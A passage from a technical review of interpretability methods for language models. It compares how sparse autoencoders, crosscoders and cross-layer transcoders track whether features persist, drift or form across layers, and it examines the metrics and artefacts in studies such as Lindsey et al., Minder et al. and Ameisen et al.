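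The two studies also differ on where features are most stable. In Gemma, decoder matching improved in the second half of the model, while in GPT-2 small the correlations showed the most turnover in late layers. The difference could come from the models and SAEs or from the matching criteria. For example, a late feature could keep its direction but become active on somewhat different tokens, and would then persist by decoder matching but disappear by correlation. Determining which explanation is right would require applying both criteria to the same SAEs.

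### Feature-flow graphs

To find out where a feature came from, one also needs to look inside the layer. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used SAEs at four points in each layer: the incoming stream, the attention output, the MLP output and the outgoing stream. They took the decoder direction of a feature in the outgoing stream and found its highest cosine with any feature at each of the other three points. The pattern of these three scores suggests an origin:

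| Match in the incoming stream | Match in attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the earlier stream |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by this layer |
| Low | High | Newly created by this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

The cutoffs for "high" and "low" differ from layer to layer. Repeating the search backwards from one layer to the next gives a flow graph, which shows the feature's predecessors in earlier layers. Unlike a permutation, this method allows several features to share one predecessor. Linking each feature to its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity also predicted the next state more accurately than the permutations did in a comparison between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B.

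The search needs no text, but Laptev and colleagues tested it on samples of general web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. For each active feature, they checked which of its three closest matches were active on the same token. The results largely agreed with the cosines. For instance, features that were active with their MLP match, but not with their match in the earlier stream, tended to have a high cosine with the MLP match and a low cosine with the stream match. Origins were most uncertain in layers 0–5. From about layer 16, more and more features came from the earlier stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP.

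The largest group of features in Gemma had no active predecessor, and Laptev and colleagues call this group "From nowhere". They suggest that it may reflect sporadic activity or matching errors. The same feature could also change groups from one text to another. Few features came from attention in Gemma, but many did in Llama when the researchers used SAEs that another team had trained. They suspect that their own attention SAEs for Gemma were poor, which would have made many features seem to come from elsewhere or from nowhere.

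They next ablated predecessors, subtracting each one's decoder direction times its activation strength, to see whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so the ranking helps identify what the later feature depends on. When a feature had several active predecessors, switching it off usually required removing all of them. Even then, it often stayed active, which suggests that the method had missed some dependencies.

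For the steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues chose ten features related to advanced physics, built flow graphs for them and selected related features from other layers. They then suppressed these features while the model completed a sentence about theoretical physics. A language model rated how much the text was about physics and how coherent it was. Suppressing features across many layers struck a better balance between removing physics and keeping the text coherent than suppressing only the original ten, and it was less sensitive to the strength chosen. When they tried to promote topics such as weddings or religion, intervening at several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. The researchers selected the features partly by reading their descriptions, so the results show that the graphs help people find useful features but are weaker evidence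 that the automatic links are accurate.

A graph from Laptev and colleagues shows that a feature's apparent history can depend on the similarity cutoff. The graph traces a particle-physics feature at layer 24 back to layer 0. The cosine with the best match in the earlier stream is 0.48 at layer 17 and 0.3 at layer 7, compared with 0.79 and 0.82 for the best MLP matches at those layers. Laptev and colleagues interpret both as existing features that the MLP modified. In their experiments on promoting topics, however, they ended the graph wherever the cosine with the earlier stream fell below 0.5. By that rule, the particle-physics feature would have begun at layer 17, and with a cutoff of 0.4 it would have begun at layer 7. Without a cutoff, a graph always reaches the first layer because a nearest neighbour always exists, and in this case the earliest ancestor is a feature described as "neglect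 or care in familial relationships".

### Using one SAE at every layer

Using the same dictionary at every layer avoids the numbering problem. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, before SAEs became common. They learned a single set of directions from the vectors of all layers, and rebuilt each vector as a sparse sum of those directions with no negative weights. Each direction has a profile showing how active it is at different depths. Directions that separated the senses of a word were mostly active in early layers, while those for longer patterns in a text became stronger later. These profiles show where a feature is generally strong, not what share of features persist on a particular token.

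Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured the two separately. They trained one SAE on the states from every layer, treating each layer's state as a separate example. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they treated the layer number $L$ as a random variable, weighted by how active feature $J$ is at each layer on token $T$, and compared its variance in different groups:

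$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\text{Var}(L)}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}.$$

The first ratio is high when individual features are active over a wide range of layers across all tokens. The second is high when they are also spread over many layers on a single token. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. Its layer variance is 9 over both tokens but 0 on each token, so the second ratio is 0. If the feature were equally active at layers 3 to 9 on both tokens, the second ratio would be 1.

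The first ratio was between 54% and 88% and generally rose with model size. The second was only about 1–10%. So the model used the same direction at different depths for different tokens, but for any one token the feature was usually active mainly at a single layer.

Drift could explain part of this result, because a feature with one fixed direction cannot match a concept whose direction changes between layers. Lawson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment after applying a tuned lens to each layer's state. Single-token activity became somewhat more spread out across layers, but the overall pattern remained. The tuned lens is only a partial correction, since it may not realign concepts that have little effect on the next-token prediction. The SAE also kept only the 32 strongest features for each state, so a concept could drop out when newer ones became stronger, even if its own signal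 had not changed.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, added a router that chooses which layer to read. It adds up the states $x_i$ from several layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(W_{\text{router}} \sum_i x_i\Big).$$

In RouteSAE, a router assigns each layer a probability for each token, and the SAE receives the state from the most probable layer, multiplied by that probability. The researchers tested it on layers 3–11 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active features per token, the number of interpretable features was 22.5% higher than with the best ordinary SAE, which read only layer 11. Choosing layers at random sometimes yielded even more, so at least part of the gain probably came from having access to several layers. RouteSAE does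 not measure what share of features persist across layers, because it reads only one layer per token and so cannot distinguish a feature that lasts for eight layers from one that lasts for one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not yet optimised for finding features that extend across layers.

### False births and deaths

Comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer can show how much apparent change comes from the method, because no concept can appear or disappear between them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs of the same size trained with different sparsity settings. It counts two features as a match if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7, and reports matches for 76% of the features in a dictionary of 512 but only 50% in one of 32,768. If those SAEs had come from neighbouring layers, a quarter to a half of the features would have seemed to disappear.

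Changing only the random seed can also alter what a feature covers. Suvorikova and colleagues trained several SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of a very small model, using the same children's stories. They then distributed each feature's share of the total squared activation among its counterparts in a way that kept the overall mismatch low. Two features had the same top words, "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of the first feature's share went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's share. The first feature was nearly a part of the second, which a one-to-one match would hide.

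Two features with high cosine similarity don't necessarily do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used the image model DINOv2 to test whether the effect of removing a feature carried over to its match in an SAE trained with a different seed. At layer 6, 208 of 512 strong matches failed the test, though no random pairing passed.

Splitting causes a more systematic error. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for French, and the next has several features with the same direction, each active on a different portion of the French texts. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if one of these features has a fraction $q$ of the original feature's total squared activation, the similarity between its activity and the original's is $\sqrt{q}$. (They don't subtract the averages, but for rarely active features the result is close to the correlation.) If the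 original splits evenly into two features, both similarities are 0.71. By Balcells and colleagues' threshold of 0.95, one feature has disappeared and two new ones have appeared, although the model still represents French exactly as before. One of the new features would need at least about 90% of the total squared activation to count as a continuation of the original.

In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stops activating wherever a more specific feature can represent the same concept. For example, a "French" feature might stop activating on French recipes because a "French recipe" feature represents both the language and the type of text. Someone tracking only the "French" feature would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the language in those texts.

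The choice of threshold is partly subjective. Balcells and colleagues chose 0.95 by judging whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing and adjusting the threshold accordingly. A language model had written those descriptions, and some were wrong. For example, it described a feature that was active on the words "pad" and "pads" as about padding or cushioning.

A strict threshold may also favour features for single tokens. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared descriptions of features matched between neighbouring layers. Their average similarity was 0.68 for the strongest matches and 0.16 for the weakest, but most of the strongest matches were features for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Scott". The long-lived "panic" feature in GPT-2 small fits this pattern too. A count of the strongest matches may therefore reflect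 how long a model retains information about which word it has read more than how long it represents an abstract concept such as sarcasm.

Persistence figures also vary widely between models. In Geneformer, a transformer that reads gene activity in cells instead of text, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found decoder matches at the next layer for only 2–3% of features. Geneformer may rebuild its representations at every layer, or its SAEs may divide them differently each time. Training a second SAE on the same layer would help to distinguish these explanations. If, for example, 60% of features had a match between two SAEs at layer 5 and 55% had one between layers 5 and 6, most of the failed matches between layers would have occurred even without a change of layer. Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning the features of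 several layers together.

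## What does one dictionary trained on many layers reveal?

A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation strength per token but a separate decoder direction at every layer, so a feature can stay the same while its direction changes from layer to layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an Anthropic note they describe as preliminary.

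### From one layer to many

At each token, the crosscoder takes the states $h^{(l)}$ from all the chosen layers, multiplies each by its own encoder matrix and adds up the results. Each layer then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's state from the shared list $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{in}}^{(l)} h^{(l)} + b_{\text{in}}\Big), \qquad \hat h^{(l)} = W_{\text{out}}^{(l)} z + b_{\text{out}}^{(l)}.$$

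ReLU sets negative values to zero. If $d_i^{(l)}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $l$, training minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert h^{(l)} - \hat h^{(l)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^{(l)} \rVert.$$

The length of $d_i^{(l)}$, called the decoder norm, is how far each unit of the feature's activation moves the reconstructed state at layer $l$. The penalty includes this norm because training could otherwise halve a feature's activation and double its decoder vectors, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

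In the invented four-layer model, French text produces the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) after the four layers. One crosscoder feature can represent French by using those vectors as its decoder directions, even though the first two are perpendicular. The four vectors have norms of 1, 1, 1.41 and 1.41.

### Why the penalty favours layer-specific features

The penalty sums the norms of a feature's decoder vectors across layers. One could instead concatenate these vectors and penalise the norm of the result, $\sqrt{\sum_l \lVert d_i^{(l)} \rVert^2}$. The choice affects how many layers a feature seems to persist through.

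Suppose a concept always activates its feature with strength 1, and moves the stream by a length $a_l$ at layer $l$. If the decoder vector has the right direction and length $n_l$, that layer contributes $(a_l - n_l)^2 + \lambda n_l$ to the loss. The best length is

$$n_l = \max(0,\; a_l - \lambda/2).$$

This threshold applies to each layer separately. If $\lambda = 0.8$ and a concept has length 1 at one layer and 0.3 at another, the feature's norms at those layers are 0.6 and 0. The alternative penalty shrinks all of a feature's norms by the same proportion, which gives 0.62 and 0.19, so the feature keeps a nonzero norm at the weaker layer.

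The alternative also penalizes one shared feature less than two separate ones. A feature with a norm of 1 at each of two layers adds 1.41 to the penalty, while two separate features, one for each layer, add 2. Summing the norms gives 2 in both cases. Summing therefore makes a crosscoder's loss directly comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs, which is partly why Lindsey and colleagues used it in all their experiments. They note that the alternative reconstructs activations across the whole model more accurately for a given number of active features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues use crosscoders to compare two models instead of several layers, and report that the alternative doesn't produce features exclusive to one model.

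Summed norms still allow layers to share features, because the number of features is limited. A feature used at ten layers reduces the error at all ten but takes up only one place in the dictionary.

### Thirteen features or three

Lindsey and colleagues give an example of how sharing features across layers should reduce duplication. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream from layer $L$ onward. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, which is active when both are. All three are still present at layer $L+4$. Separate SAEs would have features 1 and 2 at five layers each and feature 3 at three layers, 13 in total. In a diagram of what causes each feature, most arrows would only connect a feature to itself one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would have three features, and its diagram would show only that features 1 and 2 produce feature 3.

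This also shortens explanations. If a feature at layer 10 depends on one that first appeared at layer 1, researchers can link the two directly instead of tracing a copy in every layer between. However, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting causal account probably differs from what the model does. For example, if layer 6 deleted the feature and wrote it back in a new direction, the direct link would not show that.

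In the example, two layers build feature 3 together. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. It spreads a feature over neurons in several layers, whereas ordinary superposition spreads it over many neurons in one layer. Since each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, two neighbouring MLPs can read nearly the same input and work almost in parallel. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it could well divide one step among several layers. Researchers don't know how many features a model can store this way, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no published limit.

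### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs to see whether trained models share features across layers. They first rescaled each layer's activations so that all the layers counted about equally. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a considerably lower loss. The layers must therefore contain a lot of repeated structure that one feature can represent at several layers.

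At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Training a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes about as much computation as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each, or 180,000 in all. But for a given reconstruction error, the crosscoder had clearly fewer active features across the whole model. This count favours crosscoders if features persist, because a concept present at all 18 layers counts once for a crosscoder and up to 18 times for the SAEs.

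Lindsey and colleagues then plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features against depth. Most peaked at one layer and weakened on both sides. Sometimes the norm dropped suddenly, but often it faded gradually, and many features had a substantial norm at most or even all layers. The decoder directions were much more stable than chance would produce, but they still drifted a lot, even across layers where the norm stayed high. One feature kept nearly the same direction wherever it was strong, while another lasted through the whole model even though its direction changed rapidly.

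They conclude that the residual connections do not simply pass these features along. For the directions to change, something must write to the stream, but it need not be processing those concepts. Gangloff's results for pseudo-concepts suggest that much of the drift is common to everything in the stream.

A crosscoder can also cover several models at once. When Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, one group of features covered the early layers of all three and another covered the late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared one group and the smallest model had its own. Perhaps larger models develop new kinds of representation mainly in their middle layers, though the researchers had not yet examined the features responsible for this difference.

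### Before and after an MLP

Another experiment applied a crosscoder to a single MLP. The encoder received only the stream entering the MLP, and the decoders had to rebuild both that stream and the MLP's output. The output's share of a feature's total norm is $n_{\text{post}}/(n_{\text{pre}} + n_{\text{post}})$, where $n_{\text{pre}}$ and $n_{\text{post}}$ are the feature's norms in the input and output. These shares formed three distinct clusters: features in the input only, features in both, and features in the output only, which the MLP appears to have computed.

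Because the encoder receives only the input, one can estimate what each new feature was computed from, using the same products of encoder and decoder weights that help match separate SAEs. One new feature was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its strongest inputs was active on one of these words in certain contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often found that an MLP turned specific instances into a more general concept in this way, but the observation is anecdotal.

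The shared features may explain some of the drift. Lindsey and colleagues compared the input and output directions of features with a share between 0.3 and 0.7. The cosine between the two directions was positive but fairly low on average, and it varied a lot. The researchers suggest that MLPs pass on many features with their meaning unchanged but write them in a new direction. For example, if a feature has the direction (1, 0) in the stream and the MLP adds (0.2, 0.5) whenever the feature is active, the cosine between the two is 0.37. The feature's new direction is the sum, (1.2, 0.5), which is 23 degrees from the old one.

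McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *Gemma Scope 2*. They trained dictionaries to predict an MLP's output from its input, with and without an extra linear path from input to output. The linear path can carry features that the MLP passes on with only their directions rotated, which leaves the dictionary free to represent what the MLP newly computes. Adding the path improved reconstruction at the same sparsity, but it also added parameters, so some improvement was likely anyway.

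### Restricting what a feature can read

The basic crosscoder is acausal, so a feature used to rebuild layer 3 may depend on the state at layer 15. This makes it a poor guide to when a concept appears. Suppose a model first represents "bank" as a riverbank at layer 8. A riverbank feature could activate because of the state at layer 8 and still have a decoder vector at layer 2 that helps rebuild the usual early state for the word "bank". Its norm at layer 2 would wrongly suggest that the riverbank meaning was already represented there.

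Lindsey and colleagues tested two restricted designs:

| Design | Layers a feature reads | Layers it rebuilds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All | All | Lowest loss for a given number of features |
| Locally masked | A window of neighbouring layers | The same window | Loss improved steadily as the window widened |
| Weakly causal | One | That layer and all later ones | Slightly cheaper to train than the acausal design for the same loss, but needed 3–4 times as many features |

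The researchers had hoped that local windows would give most of the benefit for less computation. But performance improved steadily as the window widened, with no size standing out, and a masked crosscoder did about as well as a smaller acausal one trained with the same amount of compute. If nearly all features had lasted for, say, four layers, widening the window beyond four should have brought little further improvement. The steady gain suggests that the number of layers a feature lasts varies widely.

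Barez and colleagues call a crosscoder "causal" if it reads only from layers up to the one it is reconstructing. Reading from a single layer is stricter and has an advantage here. If a feature reads only layer 6, the information that activates it must be available at that layer, though it could also have been available earlier, because the design doesn't ensure that the feature reads the first possible layer. The cross-layer transcoder is stricter still and predicts only the MLPs' outputs.

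Gemma Scope 2, a release from Google, made weakly causal crosscoders widely available for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each crosscoder has between about 64,000 and a million features and covers four layers, at relative depths of about 0.25, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85. The number of layers is small because, in a straightforward implementation, both the computation and the number of parameters grow with the square of the number of layers, since features at every layer need decoders for all later ones. Skipping the calculations for inactive features makes the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the parameters still take up a lot of memory.

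To save further computation, McDougall and colleagues started each crosscoder from SAEs they had already trained on the separate layers. At first they combined features from all four SAEs, but many represented roughly the same concept at different layers. So they went through the SAEs from the earliest layer to the latest, and each time they chose a feature, they excluded the feature in each later SAE whose encoder row had the highest dot product with the chosen feature's decoder direction. They then began training with many features active at once and lowered the number over 50,000 steps.

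The step that removes duplicates is a form of feature matching, so it can make the same errors. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the first two layers used are 16 and 31. If directions turned as quickly as in Gangloff's models, with a cosine of 0.89 from one layer to the next, and each turn were unrelated to the others, the cosine across those 15 layers would be only about 0.17. The procedure could then easily miss a feature that persisted or remove an unrelated one. Training can correct such mistakes, but in the example McDougall and colleagues show, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values.

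The wide spacing also limits how precisely these crosscoders can show when a feature forms. A feature that reads layer 31 could have formed anywhere from layer 17 onwards, or even earlier if the procedure missed its counterpart at layer 16. McDougall and colleagues say the release could help to solve open problems, including whether there are persistent features that can be matched across neighbouring layers and how multi-layer dictionaries might help to find them.

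### What a decoder norm measures

It is tempting to treat a feature's norms as a record of how strongly the concept is present at each layer. Suppose for simplicity that only one feature matters, that the average state at each layer is zero, and that there is no sparsity penalty. The decoder vector that minimises the error is then

$$d^{(l)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,h^{(l)}]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}.$$

This is a weighted average of the states on tokens where the feature is active, divided by a constant. The norm therefore measures how much the typical state at layer $l$ shifts when the feature is active, whatever the reason for the shift.

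If a concept's norms at four successive layers are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, each layer may be computing part of the concept from its input, or the first may compute all of it and the rest may only detect and strengthen it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that gradual formation fits both accounts, and that one would need to study the circuits to choose between them. It could help to remove the concept after the first layer. If the later layers' additions also disappear, those layers were probably amplifying the concept, and if the additions remain, the layers were probably computing it from something else.

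Fading is also ambiguous, because each layer's activations are rescaled before training. As the norm of the residual stream grows, this rescaling shrinks even a signal that no layer changes. At GPT2-XL's rate of growth, the signal's rescaled norm would fall to 64% of its original value after ten layers.

A crosscoder also gives a feature the same profile across layers on every token. Its contribution at layer $l$ has length $z_i \lVert d_i^{(l)} \rVert$, so if the norm at layer 9 is twice the norm at layer 3, the contribution is twice as large on every token. A model might recognise French at layer 3 in a text full of accents and only at layer 9 in one without any. The crosscoder would have to average the two cases or use two features. In the dictionaries of Lawson and colleagues, the layer at which a feature was active varied widely between tokens, so such cases may be common.

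Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether a feature with large norms at many layers actually depends on all of them. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features each. They divided the sum of a feature's eight decoder norms by the largest norm. The result, norm coherence, is 1 if a single layer has all the weight and 8 if the layers are equal. They then replaced one layer's input to the crosscoder with zeros and measured the relative change $S_i^{(l)}$ in the feature's activation. Functional coherence is

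$$\frac{\sum_l S_i^{(l)}}{\max_l S_i^{(l)}}.$$

A feature with norms of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 across four layers has a norm coherence of 3.6. If removing each layer in turn changes the feature's activation by 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, its functional coherence is only 1.25.

In Pythia-410M, features had similar norms at nearly all the layers (average norm coherence above 7), but their activation depended on about two layers (average functional coherence about 2). Demou and colleagues conclude that ordinary crosscoders largely fail to learn features that span many layers.

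That conclusion is too strong if it is about where concepts are present. If the same signal is in all eight layers, the encoder needs to read it at only one of them, and the loss doesn't reward reading it at the others. Every feature in a weakly causal crosscoder has a functional coherence of 1 by design, including those that last to the final layer. Functional coherence shows where the crosscoder gets its information, but neither it nor the norms alone can establish how long the model keeps that information.

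A language model classified only 128 to 405 features in each ordinary crosscoder as representing a meaning, and thousands as representing surface patterns such as digits or punctuation. On six classification tasks, the ordinary crosscoders scored 13–18 points below single-layer SAEs in three of the four models. Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways. They built each feature's weights at all the layers from a shared set of patterns, and during training they hid each layer's input at random 5% of the time while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. Together, the changes roughly doubled functional coherence and raised the number of meaningful features to between 1,195 and 3,319.

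It isn't clear that spreading features over more layers caused this improvement. Hiding layers favors features that don't depend on any one layer, so functional coherence should rise almost by construction. On the classification tasks, the shared patterns alone gave average scores of 74–82, and adding the random hiding lowered them to 68–74. The results also come from one training run per design on each model.

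### Does the sparsity penalty distort the norms?

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the penalty on summed norms can make features look exclusive when they are not. They trained crosscoders on layer 13 of two versions of Gemma 2 2B, from before and after its chat training. The norms formed three clear clusters. One held 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most of them were not specific to it.

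Minder and colleagues describe two ways a feature can falsely appear exclusive to one model. In complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in one model, and the penalty reduces its norm there to zero, leaving the missing signal in the reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the second model has the same concept, but the crosscoder rebuilds it there from other features. To detect these problems, the researchers scaled a supposedly chat-only feature's contribution to the chat model to best predict the other model's activations. A scale near zero, relative to the scale for the chat model, confirms that the feature is exclusive. Applying the same test separately to the error and the reconstruction shows which problem occurred.

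The threshold derived earlier for two models also applies to layers, because the penalty has the same form. Take a concept whose true strength at seven layers is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, the norms are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the concept seems to appear one layer too late and vanish one layer too early. After rescaling the peak to 1, as Lindsey and colleagues did in their plots, the second value is 0.17 instead of 0.5, so the concept also seems to form more abruptly than it does. The size of the effect in practice depends on $\lambda$ and on how strongly features activate.

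Decoupling could split one long-lived concept into two features, one for layers 1 to 9 and one for layers 10 to 18. With summed norms, the penalty for this is no higher than for a single feature covering all 18 layers. The split takes up an extra place in the dictionary, so features may seem shorter-lived in larger dictionaries, which have room for more splits.

Limited space in the dictionary can have the opposite effect, making concepts look more persistent than they are. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a dictionary on two models and found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. In simulated data, the exclusive features became unusually active when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. Their explanation is that a shared feature improves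 the reconstruction of both models, so an exclusive one has to represent more to be worth including. The imbalance could be much greater across 18 layers, and a concept that exists at only one layer may be missing from the dictionary or merged with others.

The test that Minder and colleagues used on two models would have to be adapted to compare layers, because it checks for the feature's old direction in the other model, and a concept's direction may be quite different several layers away. One could instead fit a new direction at layer $l$ by applying the formula for $d^{(l)}$ to the reconstruction error there. If the feature's activation still predicts part of that error, the penalty has probably shrunk the feature too much.

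BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity, avoids most of the trouble in comparisons between models. It keeps a fixed average number of the strongest features per token and puts no penalty on their norms. Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder in which most of the features that looked exclusive to one model really were. They also added features from the chat model to the original model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Adding the half of the features with the most lopsided norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few words of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the penalised crosscoder, the norms did not identify the more important half. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason.

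The evidence on layers is consistent with a similar distortion. Lindsey and colleagues used the penalty and found norms that mostly peaked at one layer, whereas Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK and found nearly equal norms across eight layers. But Demou and colleagues took all their layers from the middle of the model, where neighbouring states are very similar, and the two studies used different models. Training both kinds of crosscoder on the same layers of one model would show how much the penalty contributes.

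If the penalty mainly makes features look narrower, the finding that many features have a substantial norm at most layers is fairly safe. The sharp boundaries are less certain, including the three clusters before and after an MLP, which resemble the clusters that Minder and colleagues showed to be misleading. *ChronoLens* (2026), which applies crosscoders to different languages and historical periods, uses a control that could help. It accepts that a crosscoder distinguishes its conditions only if it has at least twice as many condition-specific features as a control crosscoder. For layers, one could train the control on several copies of a single layer, each rotated differently. Any feature that seemed specific to one copy would be an artefact.

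### How features combine

Even accurate norms would show only which features are present at each layer, not how the next layer uses them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much can be explained by considering features one at a time. If $w_k$ contains the input weights of neuron $k$ in an MLP, each active feature contributes $z_i\,(w_k \cdot d_i)$ to the neuron's input. For example, if four features contribute 3, 3, 2 and 2, the largest feature's share is 30%. The largest feature's share also averaged 30% in crosscoders trained on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. Because a neuron responds nonlinearly to its total input, one usually can't work out what it does from the largest contribution alone.

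When the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron, for each token, in the model's middle layer, they preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features had recovered. They then trained crosscoders with an extra penalty on all but the largest contribution. The largest feature's share could rise to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and with one setting of the penalty, the largest features alone preserved 63% of the performance. So different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well but imply very different numbers of features per neuron.

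The reconstructions also became less useful in deeper layers. When they used all the features, they recovered more than 90% of the first MLP's contribution to the model's performance but only 13% of the last one's. The main crosscoder was small, with 1,536 features for a stream of 768 numbers, and the method covers MLPs but not attention. Still, a concept that seems to fade in the last layers of such a crosscoder may remain in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

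## Can a feature be traced to the layer that computed it?

A crosscoder can show that a feature is strong at layer 10, but not whether that layer computed it, amplified it or only received it through the residual stream. An SAE trained on the stream at layer 10 can have the same feature active in all three cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers model what a layer adds to the stream instead of what the stream contains.

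### Transcoders

A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output. If $x^{(l)}$ is the input to the MLP at layer $l$, the prediction is

$$z^{(l)} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x^{(l)} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y^{(l)} = W_{\text{dec}}z^{(l)} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to approximate a densely active MLP with a wider one in which few features are active at once.

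Suppose a signal for French reaches layer 6 with strength 3. If the MLP adds nothing to it, the transcoder needs no French feature at that layer. If the MLP raises the strength to 4, the transcoder needs a French feature to supply the extra 1. A transcoder therefore leaves out signals that the residual stream only carries, but includes those that an MLP amplifies.

Later layers probably often amplify signals from earlier ones, since normalisation weakens those signals as the residual stream grows. Transcoders trained layer by layer could then have a French feature at layer 6, another at layer 7, and so on.

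### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combine these repeated features using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$z^{(k)} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{(k)}x^{(k)}), \qquad \hat y^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)} z^{(k)}.$$

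JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the error in all the predicted MLP outputs plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert D_i^{(l)} \rVert\, z_i^{(l)}\big),$$

where $D_i^{(l)}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector.

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to the model's output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. For a source feature $s$ at layer $l_s$ and a target feature $t$ at a later layer $l_t$, both at the same position, the direct edge (leaving out attention and normalisation) is

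$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{l=l_s}^{l_t - 1} d_s^{(l)} \cdot e_t.$$

Here $d_s^{(l)}$ is what the source writes at layer $l$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads.

Imagine a model that chooses a French word in two steps. Its layer-1 MLP detects French, the MLPs at layers 2 to 4 strengthen the signal, and the layer-5 MLP uses it to compute "say a French word". Separate transcoders would produce a chain of four French features leading to the layer-5 feature. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could have one French feature that reads its input at layer 1. Suppose its activation is 2 and its writes at layers 1 to 4 have dot products of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 with the target feature's encoder. The edge is then 2 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 2. The graph links "French" directly to "say a French word" and doesn't show layers 2 to 4 as separate steps.

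Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with both methods. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced these to features at layer 1. In their comparison of the two methods, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

But besides repetition, the longer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which features for the city and the country reinforced each other through several layers. The CLT's shorter graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

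The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traced the answer to an earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model had attended to that word. If attention brings a feature to a new position, a CLT can't show why the model attended to the position it came from.

### Does the replacement behave like the model?

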